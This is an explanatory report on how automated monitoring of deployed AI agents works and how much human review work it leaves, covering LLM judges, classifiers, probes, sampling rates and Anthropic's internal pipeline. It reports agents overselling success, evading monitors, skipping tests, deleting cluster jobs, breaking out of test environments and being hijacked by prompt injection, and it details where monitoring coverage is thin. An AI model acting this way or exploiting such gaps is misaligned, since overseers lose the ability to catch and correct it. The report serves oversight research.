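# Automated monitoring of deployed AI systems and its effect on human oversight workload

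## What is automated monitoring of a deployed AI system?

Automated monitoring of a deployed AI system means using software, often a second AI model, to check what the system does while people are using it and flag errors, misuse and dangerous actions. Companies do this because AI systems now produce far more activity than their staff can read. People still have to review what the software flags, decide whether it matters and deal with the consequences. How much activity the software reads, how many of the real problems it catches and how much work it leaves for people are separate questions. A company can truthfully advertise that it monitors all its traffic while missing half the problems in it, or it can catch nearly all of them but flag more than its reviewers can handle.

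*Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems* (Rao, Keller and colleagues, 2026), a report from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines a system as deployed once it is at least partly in operation. It defines monitoring as any measurement from then on, whether continuous or not. This definition is very broad and would include a customer survey.

In the narrower sense that matters for workload, a monitor is an automated tool that reads an AI system's activity and marks what looks wrong. It can be quite simple. For example, *A pipeline for transcript analysis using Inspect Scout*, from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes ready-made scanners, including one that finds attempts to use an unavailable tool. The software can run such scanners on thousands of records in parallel. Subtler questions usually call for an LLM judge, a language model that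 assesses the record against written criteria. The monitor's mark is called a flag, and passing a flagged case to a person is called escalation.

### One coding session, from request to record

Much of the public data on AI systems at work comes from coding agents. An AI agent is an AI model that carries out a task in many steps by using tools such as a command line, a browser or a database.

Suppose a developer asks a coding agent to fix a failing login test. The agent software sends the request to a language model, along with any earlier conversation. The model replies with a tool call, such as a command to run the test. The software runs the command, adds the output to the conversation and sends everything back to the model. Later tool calls might open a file, edit it and rerun the test. The loop ends when the model replies without a tool call, in this case to tell the developer that the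 test now passes.

Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026), in *TraceLab*, call each turn of this loop a step, the steps that serve one instruction a request, and the whole interaction a session. They collected 4,265 sessions from 43 developers who used Anthropic's Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex. The median session had 25 tool calls. The mean was 101 because a few sessions were very long (the top one per cent had more than 1,400 calls each).

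Both programs log every session by default. The log holds the user's messages, the agent's written output, each tool call with its exact arguments, each result, and the time of every event. It also holds the model's reasoning, but in encrypted form, so someone with only the log can see what the agent did but not the reasoning that led to it. A record of what the model was told, wrote and did is called a transcript.

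An agent's finished work doesn't show everything the agent did. On GitHub, the code-hosting site, agents submit their work as a pull request, a proposed change for others to review. Richards, Horikawa and colleagues (2026) point out in *AgentLogs* that a pull request leaves out which files the agent read, which commands it ran, whether it ran the tests, and what it did when they failed. Only the log records these details. The researchers gathered the logs of 635,886 sessions on public projects, with about 75.6 million entries and an average of 45.6 tool calls per session.

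A transcript also contains two accounts of the same events, the log of executed actions and the agent's own narration of them. *Plans They Abandon, Reports They Author* (2026) separates the two in 5,851 coding sessions, which contain 355,942 tool calls and 41,622 written responses. The accounts can disagree, so a monitor can check whether they match.

### What monitors look for

The most mundane targets of monitoring are ordinary errors and declining quality. In *SWE-chat*, Baumann, Padmakumar and colleagues (2026) studied almost 18,000 coding sessions that developers had agreed to share. They ran Semgrep, a program that searches code for insecure patterns, on the project before and after each change. This kind of check doesn't need a language model. Changes written almost entirely by agents introduced 0.47 new security findings per thousand lines, compared with 0.12 for changes written by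 humans.

False claims of success are harder to find, because the agent's closing message looks the same whether or not it is true. In one SWE-chat session, the agent reported a successful fix and the user replied with a screenshot showing that the feature was still broken. Baumann and colleagues report that the research group Transluce found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions.

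Agents also take actions the user did not authorise. Another SWE-chat user asked the agent to update a README file (a project's introductory notes), and it began running installation commands. The user was watching and stopped it. In March 2026, an internal agent at Meta exposed sensitive user and company data for two hours before anyone caught it, according to *We Can't Monitor AI Agents at Scale. Here's What It Will Take* (Srikumar and Nguyen, 2026).

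Problems can come from the user, as when someone asks a chatbot for help with a weapon. They can also come from an outside attacker, through no fault of the user or the model. Srikumar and Nguyen describe a web page with hidden instructions that sent Comet, Perplexity's browsing agent, to a user's banking site to extract the login details. Planting commands in text that an agent will read is called prompt injection.

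NIST's scheme covers more than these five targets. Rao and colleagues sort monitoring into six categories, each with a guiding question. The examples in the right-hand column are for a coding agent and do not come from NIST.

| Category | Guiding question | Example for a coding agent |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system still work as intended? | Do more of its changes fail their tests than last month? |
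| Operational | Is the service consistent across its infrastructure? | Are tool calls timing out? |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Does it announce success when the test still fails? |
| Security | Is the system safe from attack and misuse? | Did text on a web page redirect it? |
| Compliance | Does the system follow the relevant laws and rules? | Did it copy customer data to a forbidden place? |
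| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Is software in general becoming less secure? |

The fit is imperfect. An agent that exceeds its instructions with no attacker involved doesn't clearly belong in any row, although NIST puts scheming and attempts to subvert a monitor under security. Reading transcripts also reveals little about the last category, because no single session contains the effect.

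NIST staff drafted the categories from a review of 23 papers, then held three workshops in April and May 2025 with people from government, industry, universities and civil society. They revised the draft in response and extended the literature review to 87 papers. Two reviewers then sorted the workshop statements by theme. The report gives total attendance as over 250, but its figures for the separate workshops add up to 216. The categories are a well-organised list of what practitioners worry about, but they do not measure how common or serious each problem is.

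The practitioners most clearly lacked agreed methods. They had no trusted standards for monitoring techniques or tools, and were often unsure what to measure or how to respond to anomalies. Companies share little information about incidents, logs are scattered across machines, and there are few reliable sets of correct answers to check a system's output against. The only barrier listed specifically under security is the difficulty of detecting deceptive behaviour, including by systems that act differently when monitored. On workload, Rao and colleagues report that human-driven monitoring is difficult to scale to keep up with rapid rollouts, and they leave open how to balance automated monitoring with human checking.

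### Testing, blocking and reading afterwards

Developers also test models before release, using some of the same tools. *Loss of Oversight*, by Taylor, Heitmann and colleagues, distinguishes auditing a model before deployment, monitoring it in operation and investigating incidents afterwards. Testing lets a developer fix a fault before it hurts anyone, but it takes place in a controlled environment. A model can respond differently to the same instruction, so a clean result does not guarantee the next run. Real users also bring situations that testers did not think of. Some models can detect that they are being tested, as Rao and colleagues note, and may therefore behave differently in real use.

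A monitor can check a deployed AI system's actions before or after they happen. A blocking monitor checks an action before the agent carries it out and can stop it. Anthropic's auto mode does this for Claude Code, according to *From Research to Product* by Apollo Research, a company that tests AI systems and monitors. An after-the-fact monitor reviews what the agent has already done. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research organisation GovAI, covers this kind of monitoring inside AI companies, where separate models review the transcripts of agents that staff use for research and model training. Human reviewers examine what the monitors flag, judge whether it is concerning and choose a response.

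The trade-off between blocking actions and reviewing them afterward is mostly about time. Blocking is appealing because some actions, such as deleting a database, are easy to prevent but may be impossible to undo. But a blocking monitor has to assess each action without seeing what comes next, and everyone waits while it does. In the *TraceLab* data, the median session lasts about five minutes. A check that took two seconds per tool call would add 50 seconds to a session with 25 calls, and each false alarm would interrupt legitimate work. An after-the-fact monitor can review the whole transcript without a time limit, but by the time it detects a data leak, the data may have been public for two hours.

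### The human work at stake

Monitoring affects three kinds of human work: reading transcripts, approving actions and responding to incidents. People read transcripts to check whether anything went wrong. They approve or reject actions during a session, when the agent requests permission to run a command. Incident response starts after something has gone wrong, and includes working out what happened, limiting the damage, telling those affected and repairing the fault.

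Reducing one kind of oversight work does not reduce the others. A blocking monitor may save a developer a hundred approvals a day without changing how much the security team has to read. A better after-the-fact monitor can even increase incident response work, because it finds incidents that would otherwise have gone unnoticed.

Reading is the easiest of the three to put a number on. METR's *Exploratory transcript analysis for estimating time savings from coding agents* (2026) covers 5,305 Claude Code transcripts that seven technical staff generated in January 2026. (METR is a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do.) For reading speed, the human validation study in *Inter-Agent Influence* (2026) offers a guide: people took 10 to 40 minutes to annotate one transcript, depending on its length. So:

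- at 10 minutes each, 5,305 transcripts take about 884 hours;
- at 40 minutes each, they take about 3,537 hours.

With a working month of 160 hours, that is between 5.5 and 22 people reading full time to keep up with seven colleagues.

This is a rough estimate. The timed transcripts recorded conversations between agents, not coding work, and the annotators had questions to answer as they read. Many coding sessions are short and would go faster, while a session with a thousand tool calls could take all day. *A Reliability Assessment of LALM Audio Judges for Full-Duplex Voice Agents* (2026) gives a lower figure, a rough internal estimate of 6 to 8 minutes for a trained person to score a five-minute voice session. Even at 6 minutes each, the METR transcripts would take about 530 hours to read, or more than three full-time readers. The number of users doesn't limit the volume either, since one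 of the seven METR staff averaged more than two main agents running at once. A company with thousands of such users could not read everything without hiring readers on the same scale, so it is more useful to ask which transcripts people should read.

### Detection rate, false alarm rate, precision and base rate

A monitor flags transcripts that appear to contain a problem, but it misses some real problems and flags some transcripts that have none. A hypothetical company might have 10,000 transcripts, 20 of which contain a real problem.

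| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Real problem | 15 | 5 | 20 |
| Harmless | 100 | 9,880 | 9,980 |
| Total | 115 | 9,885 | 10,000 |

The base rate is the share of all activity that is a real problem (20 in 10,000, or 0.2%). The detection rate, which many papers call recall, is the share of real problems that the monitor flags (15 out of 20, or 75%). The miss rate is the remaining 25%. The false alarm rate, or false positive rate, is the share of *harmless* activity that the monitor flags (100 out of 9,980, or about 1%). Precision is the share of flags that are real problems (15 out of 115, or 13%).

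People often confuse the false alarm rate with precision. In this example, 87 flags in 100 are wrong even though the false alarm rate is only 1%, because harmless transcripts far outnumber real problems. Precision therefore depends on the base rate as well as on the monitor. If 200 of the 10,000 transcripts contained real problems, the same monitor would flag 150 of them and about 98 harmless ones, and precision would rise to about 60%. The number of flags and the time each one takes largely determine how much reading is left for people.

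All four figures describe only the activity that the monitor reads. The share of an AI system's activity that a monitor reads is its coverage, which can fall to zero without anyone noticing. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* reports such a case, drawing on the company's own risk report. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's classifiers, models that screen conversations for dangerous content, did not run on its human feedback platforms, where roughly 50,000 people generated about 133 million exchanges. A setting meant only for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so the classifiers' detection rate on that traffic was zero.

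## How does a monitoring pipeline work?

A monitoring pipeline is a series of filters between an AI system's activity and the people who oversee it. Software records the activity, checks that need little computation discard most of it, a language model reads some of the rest, and a few cases reach a person who can act on them. People can keep up only because each stage passes on less than it receives. But if one stage discards a real problem, it never reaches the later stages.

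### Logging

The first stage turns raw activity into transcripts. The software has to store the messages, tool calls and results, as well as the links between them. Agents often start other agents, called sub-agents, and a monitor that can't connect a sub-agent's commands to the original request has little chance of telling whether anyone authorised them.

Later stages of the pipeline cannot review activity that was never logged. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a summary on the security blog ai.rud.is, describes a case at Anthropic. An employee whose AI use the company did not log gave an agent an open-ended task on a sensitive computing cluster. Because of outdated instructions, the agent started sub-agents with their permission checks switched off, and one of them deleted a large number of jobs. Staff found out because the jobs were gone. Anthropic believes the agent meant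 to delete only its own jobs, but has no monitoring record to confirm this.

A company can also lose the flags while keeping the transcripts, which is much less serious. When Anthropic's classifiers were off for its contractors, the same setting stopped the system from recording flags, so nobody could find the affected traffic without going back to the raw transcripts, as The Next Web notes. According to ai.rud.is, Anthropic then ran a newer model over the transcripts it had kept. Excluding deliberate testing, the model flagged 62 transcripts, and Anthropic found no evidence of concerning misuse.

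Anthropic is moving towards keeping transcripts for 30 days on its most capable models, because some attacks consist of many requests that look harmless one at a time. Customers who chose the service on the understanding that Anthropic would keep nothing lose that protection. Privacy also limits monitoring inside the company. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, mentions employees who opted out of monitoring, for example because they used Claude Code with user data that the monitor could not yet protect properly.

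### Fixed rules and small classifiers

Transcripts then go through a first filter, which uses little compute and passes on the suspicious ones. The simplest filter is a rule, a fixed condition that a programmer writes. Claude Code, for example, compares each shell command with a list of command beginnings that the user allows, and usually asks the user about anything else. A rule takes almost no compute to run and gives the same answer every time. But it checks only the form of an action, not its purpose, so a rule that looks for the usual delete command will miss a short Python script that deletes the same files.

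Rules work best when a problem almost always leaves a particular trace. In 2026 Anthropic discovered that Claude models had broken into real computer systems during security tests that should have had no internet connection. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes a search of roughly 481 million transcripts for further cases. The first stage looked for signs of internet access, such as public IP addresses and web addresses. It flagged 9.2 million transcripts, about 1.9%, which Claude then reviewed. The search found the four incidents Anthropic already knew about and no others as severe.

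An earlier, narrower search missed the fourth of those incidents. Anthropic had used an AI agent to help find the transcripts where internet access was possible, and scanned about 141,000 of them. The selection left out a set of transcripts that also had internet access, including the ones with the fourth incident, so even a perfect scan would have missed them.

A small trained classifier is more flexible than a rule. Developers collect examples of harmful and harmless text, label them, and train a model to tell them apart. In the simplest version, the software first converts a text into a list of numbers, *x*, and the classifier then calculates a score between 0 and 1:

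$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot x+b)}}$$

Training sets the weights *w* and the constant *b*. A person chooses the threshold score above which the classifier flags a text. With a lower threshold, the classifier catches more real problems but also flags more harmless text. This kind of classifier can recognise a request in wording that no rule covers, but it tends to be weak on problems unlike its training examples. It also detects only the type of problem its developers trained it to detect.

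### Monitors that read internal activity

A monitor can use a language model's activations instead of its text. Activations are long lists of numbers that the model computes between taking in words and putting out words. Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026) compares them to neural activity in a brain. A classifier that takes these numbers as its input *x* is called a probe. Probes need very little extra computation, just one multiplication per number and a sum, because the model has to compute its activations anyway in order to answer. However, a company that rents a model over the internet normally sees only the text, so it can't run a probe without further access.

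A probe gives a score without an explanation. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to get one by training two language models together. The verbalizer turns an activation into a written description, and the reconstructor tries to rebuild the activation from that description alone. If the result is close to the original, the description must have carried much of the activation's information. The method needs no hand-labeled examples, and the description is ordinary text that another monitor or a person can read.

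Even if the reconstruction is close, the description could contain a false detail that doesn't make the reconstruction worse, or leave out a small part of the activation that a monitor needs.

The main reason to monitor internal activity is that written reasoning may be getting less informative. *Interpretability team priorities update* (Lindsey, 2026) explains why Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies how models work inside, now puts more effort into this kind of monitoring. Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without writing out its reasoning, and OpenAI has reported that GPT-6 Astra's reasoning is harder to monitor than GPT-5.6 Sol's. Anthropic now runs production monitors based on tools that translate internal activity into text. Lindsey says they are not yet reliable enough to be a primary line of defence, so for now they can only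 supplement monitors that read what the model writes and does.

### LLM judges

An LLM judge is the most flexible kind of monitor, since you can change what it detects by rewriting a paragraph of its criteria instead of training a new classifier. It is also slower and more expensive than a classifier, because a large model has to process the whole text.

The criteria need to be specific, because a question like "Did the agent behave badly?" doesn't define what counts as bad. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* describes judges with detailed criteria for two kinds of behaviour, run on 8,600 real transcripts. "Overselling success" covers overconfident, misleading or false statements, such as declaring an incomplete task done or concealing an error that persists. "Monitor evasion" means weakening a monitoring or review process without the user's permission. The judges also grade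 severity, and they gave 1.9% of 4,990 SWE-chat transcripts a severe verdict for monitor evasion.

For the login-test session, criteria for overselling might read as follows (this example is invented):

> Flag the session if the agent tells the user something about its work that the log contradicts. Do not flag a mistake that the agent corrects before its last message. Give severity 1 for a harmless exaggeration, 2 if the user would waste time, 3 if the user would probably ship faulty code, and 4 if serious loss of data, money or security could follow. Name the step that supports your verdict.

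Now suppose the agent never fixed the login code. It marked the test so that the test program would skip it, and then told the developer that everything passed. The judge's output could be:

```
criterion:   overselling success
flag:        yes
severity:    3
evidence:    step 14 marks the login test as "skip";
             the closing message states that the test passes
reason:      the test never ran, so it cannot have passed
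confidence:  0.9
```

The evidence line is probably the most useful part for a human reviewer, who can go straight to step 14 instead of reading from the beginning. The confidence figure is less reliable because it is just text the model generated. Only a comparison with known answers can show whether verdicts marked 0.9 are correct 90% of the time.

Some judges see only the agent's commands, file changes and results. The agent's explanation can't mislead them, but the same command can be innocent or harmful depending on why the agent ran it. For example, deleting a folder may be exactly what the user asked for. Other judges also read the agent's written reasoning, which may state its intention outright, sometimes before it has done anything. This works only if the reasoning is available and the agent is reasonably honest in it.

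Another objection to reading the reasoning concerns how developers use the results. In *Anthropic Risk Report*, a newsletter commentary on Anthropic's August report, thezvi (2026) argues that if developers use monitoring results to shape later training, they will end up training models to hide what the monitor looks for. A company can still read the reasoning and avoid the worst of this problem by keeping flags out of training, although thezvi thinks future models will know about the monitoring anyway.

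Developers also choose whether the judge reasons before answering. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (April 2026) reports that the company first used a judge that gave its verdict immediately, and later switched to one that writes out its reasoning first. Both versions could read the agent's reasoning. Writing out the judge's reasoning takes more computing time for each record, which is another reason not to run such a judge on every record.

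### The cost of a chain

Suppose that a cheap filter costs *c*₁ per record and runs on all of them, and that an expensive judge costs *c*₂ and runs only on the share *q* that the filter passes on. The average cost per record is then

$$C = c_1 + q\,c_2$$

For example, if a filter costs 0.1 cents per record and passes 1% of records to a judge that costs 10 cents per record, the average cost is 0.1 + 0.01 × 10 = 0.2 cents per record. Sending every record to the judge would cost 10 cents per record, or 50 times as much.

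At these prices, each stage accounts for half the average cost per record, so making the filter free would only halve the bill. The share of records passed on, *q*, matters more. If the filter became less selective and *q* rose to 5%, the average cost would triple to 0.6 cents. The chain is cheaper than judging every record whenever *c*₁ is less than (1 − *q*)*c*₂, which here means whenever *q* is below 99%.

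Anthropic filtered its 481 million transcripts first, which is much cheaper at the same invented prices. The first stage would have cost about $480,000 and the second about $920,000, for a total of $1.4 million, while having the judge read every transcript would have cost $48 million.

Human review is the third stage in the formula. If the judge sends 1% of the records it reads to a reviewer, and the reviewer's time costs $10 a case, human review adds 0.01 × 0.01 × 1,000 cents, or 0.1 cents a record. That is half the combined cost of the two automated stages, even though the reviewer sees only one record in 10,000.

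Anthropic reduced the computation its constitutional classifiers need by screening in stages. These classifiers check conversations with Claude for dangerous content, such as help with biological weapons. Anthropic generates their training examples from a "constitution", a written list of permitted and forbidden content. In the first version, one classifier read every user message and another read every reply as the model produced it. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) reports that this added over 20% to the computation needed to run the model. *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026) presents a later design in which lightweight classifiers, including probes on the model's activations, screen all traffic. Only suspicious exchanges go to a more computationally intensive classifier, which reads both sides of the conversation. This design adds about 1% to the computation needed to run the model.

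Each stage in a chain can miss problems. If the filter passes on 90% of real problems and the judge flags 90% of those it receives, the chain catches 81%. Even a perfect judge would not raise that above 90%. It therefore makes sense to set the first filter's threshold low and accept many false alarms, as long as running the judge on them remains affordable.

### From flags to cases

The judge gives each flag a severity score, and the next stage sorts the flags. A company might alert someone at once about a 4, put a 3 in a queue for the day, and only count the 1s and 2s. The scores can only reflect what whoever defined the scale thought important. Anthropic reports two incidents in which Claude Mythos Preview inadvertently deleted large numbers of cluster jobs. The first-stage monitor flagged both, but neither reached a reviewer, probably because the later stage emphasised a short list of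 catastrophic risks that doesn't include accidental deletion. Anthropic says it would have liked the pipeline to surface them.

Grouping puts flags with the same cause together. If a faulty script makes 200 sessions fail in the same way, a reviewer needs only one case with a count of 200. But a real problem can resemble a familiar harmless one closely enough to be grouped with it, and then nobody opens it.

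Many cases are still too long to read, so a language model summarises them. For a transcript of a thousand tool calls, the model usually works recursively, summarising short stretches and then summarising those summaries until the result fits on a page. A detail lost in the first round cannot be recovered later. This is tolerable for a routine session but worrying if the important event is a single odd command among a thousand ordinary ones. Linking each statement in the summary to the original steps helps because the reviewer can check it.

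### Human review and response

A reviewer receives the summary and the evidence, opens the transcript if necessary, and dismisses the case or escalates it. If the reviewer wrongly dismisses a case, a problem that the software detected goes unaddressed. This happened at Anthropic, where automated monitors flagged training environments (the practice tasks on which it trains models) that models could cheat in. Human reviewers dismissed some of the flags as false alarms, so flawed environments stayed in use longer than they should have. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (August 2026) says the company is tightening the criteria for dismissing a flag.

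When a case is real, somebody has to decide how much effort it deserves. At Anthropic, the April update explains, staff report strange behaviour on the company's internal chat. They are more likely to set up a well-staffed investigation for a major problem than for a rare failure with no clear path to a serious incident. An investigation may lead them to:

- undo what the agent did and look for similar actions elsewhere;
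- add a security fix or a new monitor to prevent a repeat in the short term;
- change the training process;
- look for the root cause, and possibly publish what they find.

Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* mentions two other remedies for harmful output from Claude in general. The company can adjust the system prompt, the standing instructions that a deployed model receives before each conversation, or update the reward models that score answers during training. Adjusting the system prompt requires no retraining, while updating the reward models affects later models.

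A blocking monitor does most of this almost instantly. After the security-test incidents, Anthropic built a classifier that detects attempts to probe or escape a test environment, as well as unexpected internet access. When it flags an attempt, the software blocks the tool call before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Anthropic built a similar classifier for training but had to modify it, because a model in training learns from whatever raises or lowers its score. A monitor that interferes with the task can therefore teach the model to evade it.

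### Anthropic's internal pipeline

Anthropic's 2026 risk reports describe how these stages fit together in the system that reviews the company's own use of Claude after the fact. In February, the judge was Claude Opus 4.5. For more than 90% of employees, it checked at least 10% of Claude Code's code edits and shell commands. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, then discarded common kinds of false alarm and summarised the rest, and a researcher read the summaries and a few full transcripts.

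This reverses the usual order, since the expensive model runs first and the cheap one second. Random sampling replaces the cheap first filter. It is cruder in one respect, because a random sample is no richer in problems than the traffic it came from. But an agent can't lower its chance of being sampled by looking innocent, and sampling picks up unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour as readily as familiar ones.

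By April there were two judges. One reads only the model's output, including its written reasoning. The other also reads the prompt, which for an agent contains the conversation so far. ai.rud.is sets out the arrangement in the August report, when the first judge ran on Claude Opus 4.6 and the second on Claude Opus 4.8:

| Internal traffic | What the judge reads | Share checked |
|---|---|---:|
| Output with written reasoning, from common agent software | Output only | All |
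| Other output with written reasoning and signs of tool use | Output only | 5% |
| Tool calls that could have an impact, from common coding agents | Prompt and output | 25% |
| Other traffic with signs of tool use | Prompt and output | 0.2% |
| All other traffic | Prompt and output | 0.02%, not consistently |

The first judge has less to read and covers the most common agents completely. Everything it flags is also read by the second judge, which sees the context.

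The second judge sees more than the 25% figure suggests, because each check also includes the earlier steps. If each tool call has an independent 25% chance of triggering a check, a session with 25 calls, the median in the *TraceLab* data, has a less than 0.1% chance (0.75²⁵) of never being checked. On average, about three tool calls come after the last check, and the second judge never reads those. Actual coverage is lower than this calculation implies, because not every tool call qualifies for the 25% sample. ai.rud.is estimates coverage at roughly half of the text that passes through agent software. At a sampling rate of 0.2%, the same session would have about a 5% chance of being checked at all.

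thezvi lists what the judges look for in the August version:

- acting seriously against what the user wanted, or deceiving the user;
- making Anthropic less secure or undermining safety in general, for instance by making later models less well aligned;
- spoiling the assigned work on purpose;
- making its own activity or that of other agents harder to observe, for example by tampering with the monitors;
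- anything that contributes to one of eight risk scenarios, such as a model copying itself out of the company's control.

thezvi would add a criterion for anything the judge can't explain. That seems sensible, as the list otherwise covers only trouble that somebody at Anthropic has already imagined. It would also produce more flags, and probably a lot of them, since coding agents do many odd things for dull reasons.

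A second stage filters out the judges' false alarms and summarises the remaining flags. In April the second judge flagged about 1% of the traffic it read, and the filter removed 95% of those flags, leaving about one record in 2,000. The summarising tool then picks out the most concerning records. AI control researchers, who study how to keep AI systems safe even if the systems try to cause harm, manually review around 50 transcripts a week. The filter is the part of the pipeline that Anthropic has tested least. In April Anthropic had run only a simple test of the filter on the second judge's flags and none on the first judge's, and it regularly changed the filters without measuring how many real problems were lost as a result. More results were available by August, and thezvi concludes from them that this stage removes the great majority of false alarms but also discards many real problems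 that the judges had caught.

A second line of monitoring checks the agents' finished work. When someone proposes a change to Anthropic's shared code, a Claude model reviews it for common errors, obvious security holes, and differences between what the change is supposed to do and what it does. Automatic tests also enforce fixed rules. For example, if two machines should never exchange network traffic, a test confirms that the new code doesn't allow it. These checks apply even if no monitor read the session that produced the code, but they miss anything an agent does without submitting code, such as deleting jobs on a cluster. They also cover research code less consistently, because researchers don't always add it to the shared codebase.

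The weakest part of the design is its coverage. Anthropic acknowledges that a sufficiently well-informed model could predict some of the gaps, and that there are simple ways to disable the monitoring, which it describes only in an unpublished version of the report. Its models did not name these weaknesses when asked to guess them. That is some reassurance about today's models, but the protection depends partly on keeping the weaknesses secret. thezvi objects in particular to leaving out steps without tool calls on the theory that they can't be dangerous, since an agent can use them to plan or to persuade the user. thezvi would prefer that every output have a small random chance of being checked. The 0.02% sample is a start, but it is very small and inconsistent.

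According to ai.rud.is, all the cybersecurity incidents that led Anthropic to raise its misalignment risk rating occurred in a category of traffic that it sampled at only 0.2%. At the end of August, Anthropic announced that it had extended after-the-fact monitoring to most other internal uses of its frontier agents. It was also building controls to stop employees from accidentally running agents with weaker protections.

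## What determines how much work reaches people?

The time people spend on review depends on how many transcripts a monitor reads, how many it flags and how long each flag takes to check. The number of real problems often has little effect, because when problems are rare, almost all the flags are false alarms and reviewers spend most of their time dismissing them.

### Review time and precision

Suppose a monitor reads *N* transcripts a week, and a share *b* of them (the base rate) contain a real problem. That makes *Nb* transcripts with a problem and *N*(1 − *b*) harmless ones. With a detection rate *d* and a false alarm rate *f*, the monitor flags *Nbd* of the problems and *N*(1 − *b*)*f* of the harmless transcripts. If a person needs *t* minutes for each flag, the weekly review time is

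$$W = N\,[\,b\,d + (1-b)\,f\,]\,t$$

In the formula for precision, *N* cancels out:

$$\text{precision} = \frac{b\,d}{b\,d + (1-b)\,f}$$

A hypothetical company has a million transcripts a week, of which 1 in 10,000 contains a serious problem. Its monitor detects 90% of the problems and wrongly flags 1% of the other transcripts. A reviewer needs five minutes per flag, which is realistic only if they can work from a summary and the cited evidence. The right-hand column shows the effect of a second filter that keeps 90% of the true flags and 2% of the false ones.

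| | Monitor alone | With a second filter |
|---|---:|---:|
| Real problems flagged (of 100) | 90 | 81 |
| False flags | 9,999 | 200 |
| Cases for people | 10,089 | 281 |
| Precision | 0.9% | 29% |
| Review time per week | 841 hours | 23 hours |

Without the second filter, the company needs 21 full-time reviewers, and more than 99% of what they read is harmless. A better detection rate would barely change their workload, since catching all 100 problems would add only ten flags, or 50 minutes of review a week. Halving the false alarm rate would save about 417 hours a week.

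Axelsson (1999), in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and its Implications for the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection*, analyzed this problem for software that searches computer logs for break-ins. He assumed a million log records a day and two break-ins that leave ten records each, so the base rate is 1 in 50,000. With perfect detection and one false alarm per 100,000 harmless records, about two thirds of the alarms are real. Lowering detection to 70% reduces that share to 58%, but raising the false alarm rate to 1 in 1,000 reduces it to about 2%, even with perfect detection. Axelsson believed that a security officer would soon learn to ignore such alarms. He acknowledged that his base rate was a guess, but the same arithmetic applies to any rare event.

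The formula is easy to apply with the wrong unit, because false alarm rates can be measured per transcript or per tool call. If a monitor has a 1% false alarm rate per tool call, checks each of a transcript's 25 tool calls separately, and its false alarms are independent, it will flag 1 − 0.99²⁵, or about 22%, of harmless transcripts.

The base rate also depends on what the company counts as a problem. Transluce found agents overselling their success in 1.8% of SWE-chat sessions. At that base rate, the same monitor would have a precision of 62%. The workload would rise to about 2,170 hours, but most of that time would go to real cases.

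Using one value of *t* for all flags is also a simplification. Dismissing a false alarm might take five minutes, while investigating a real case might take an hour. The 281 cases would then need about 98 hours instead of 23. Real problems would take 81 of those hours, so filtering out every remaining false alarm would save only about 17.

### Do the two filters make the same mistakes?

In the example, the second filter greatly reduces the work that reaches people, but only if it removes 98% of the false flags it receives. A company can't establish this by testing the filter on ordinary traffic, because the filter processes only transcripts that the monitor has already flagged, and these are probably the strange-looking ones.

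Multiplying error rates from separate tests assumes that the errors are independent. If the monitor flags a harmless transcript, the filter must be no more likely to flag it than any other harmless transcript. This is doubtful when both are language models. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) notes that LLM judges share training data and model families.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured how much this matters on a different task. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. Kohli compared their answers on 1,000 items with the majority view of 100 people. If the average correlation between two judges' errors is φ, then *k* judges are worth about this many independent ones:

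$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{k}{1+(k-1)\,\phi}$$

The correlation between the judges' errors was 0.391, so the nine judges were equivalent to 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or about 2.2, independent judges. Their majority vote was right 72.0% of the time, hardly better than the best single judge at 71.8%. A majority vote of nine independent judges with the same individual error rates would have been right about 94% of the time. All nine were wrong on 51 items, compared with fewer than one expected if their errors had been independent.

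The same correlation would ruin the worked example. For two monitors with false alarm rates *f*₁ and *f*₂, the share of harmless transcripts that both flag is

$$f_1 f_2 + \phi\sqrt{f_1(1-f_1)\,f_2(1-f_2)}$$

If two monitors have false positive rates of 1% and 2% and their errors are uncorrelated, both will wrongly flag 0.02% of harmless cases, which gives the 200 false flags in the table. With a correlation of 0.391, the rate rises to 0.56%, or about 5,600 false flags, and review would take nearly 480 hours a week instead of 23. Detection would improve from 81% to about 85%, because the monitors would also agree more often on real problems.

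The 0.391 figure comes from judges answering the same question about the same text, so it may be too pessimistic for a filter with different instructions or different evidence. It still shows how sensitive the estimate is. The safest approach is to measure the filter's error rates directly on the flags it receives. In April, Anthropic had barely begun to do this for its own filter.

### When is a human check worth its cost?

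A second way to limit the workload is to decide, case by case, whether a human check is worth paying for. Suppose an AI system has made a decision, for example that a transcript is harmless, and a score puts the probability that it is right at *p*. The score has to be calibrated, which means that decisions with a score of 0.9 are right 90% of the time. If nobody checks the decision, the expected cost is (1 − *p*) times the cost of an error. Review therefore pays when

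$$(1-p)\,c_{\text{error}} > c_{\text{review}}$$

If a review costs $5 and an error costs $500, every decision with a score below 99% is worth checking. If an error costs $10, only decisions with a score below 50% are. In the worked example, only 0.9% of the monitor's flags are real, so reviewing them at $5 each is worthwhile only if a missed problem costs more than about $560. After the second filter, that threshold falls to about $17.

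The rule assumes that the reviewer is always right. If the reviewer is right with probability *h* and the AI with probability *p*, review is worthwhile only when (*h* − *p*) times the cost of an error exceeds the cost of review. A reviewer who is less reliable than the AI on a given case makes the expected outcome worse, even if review costs nothing.

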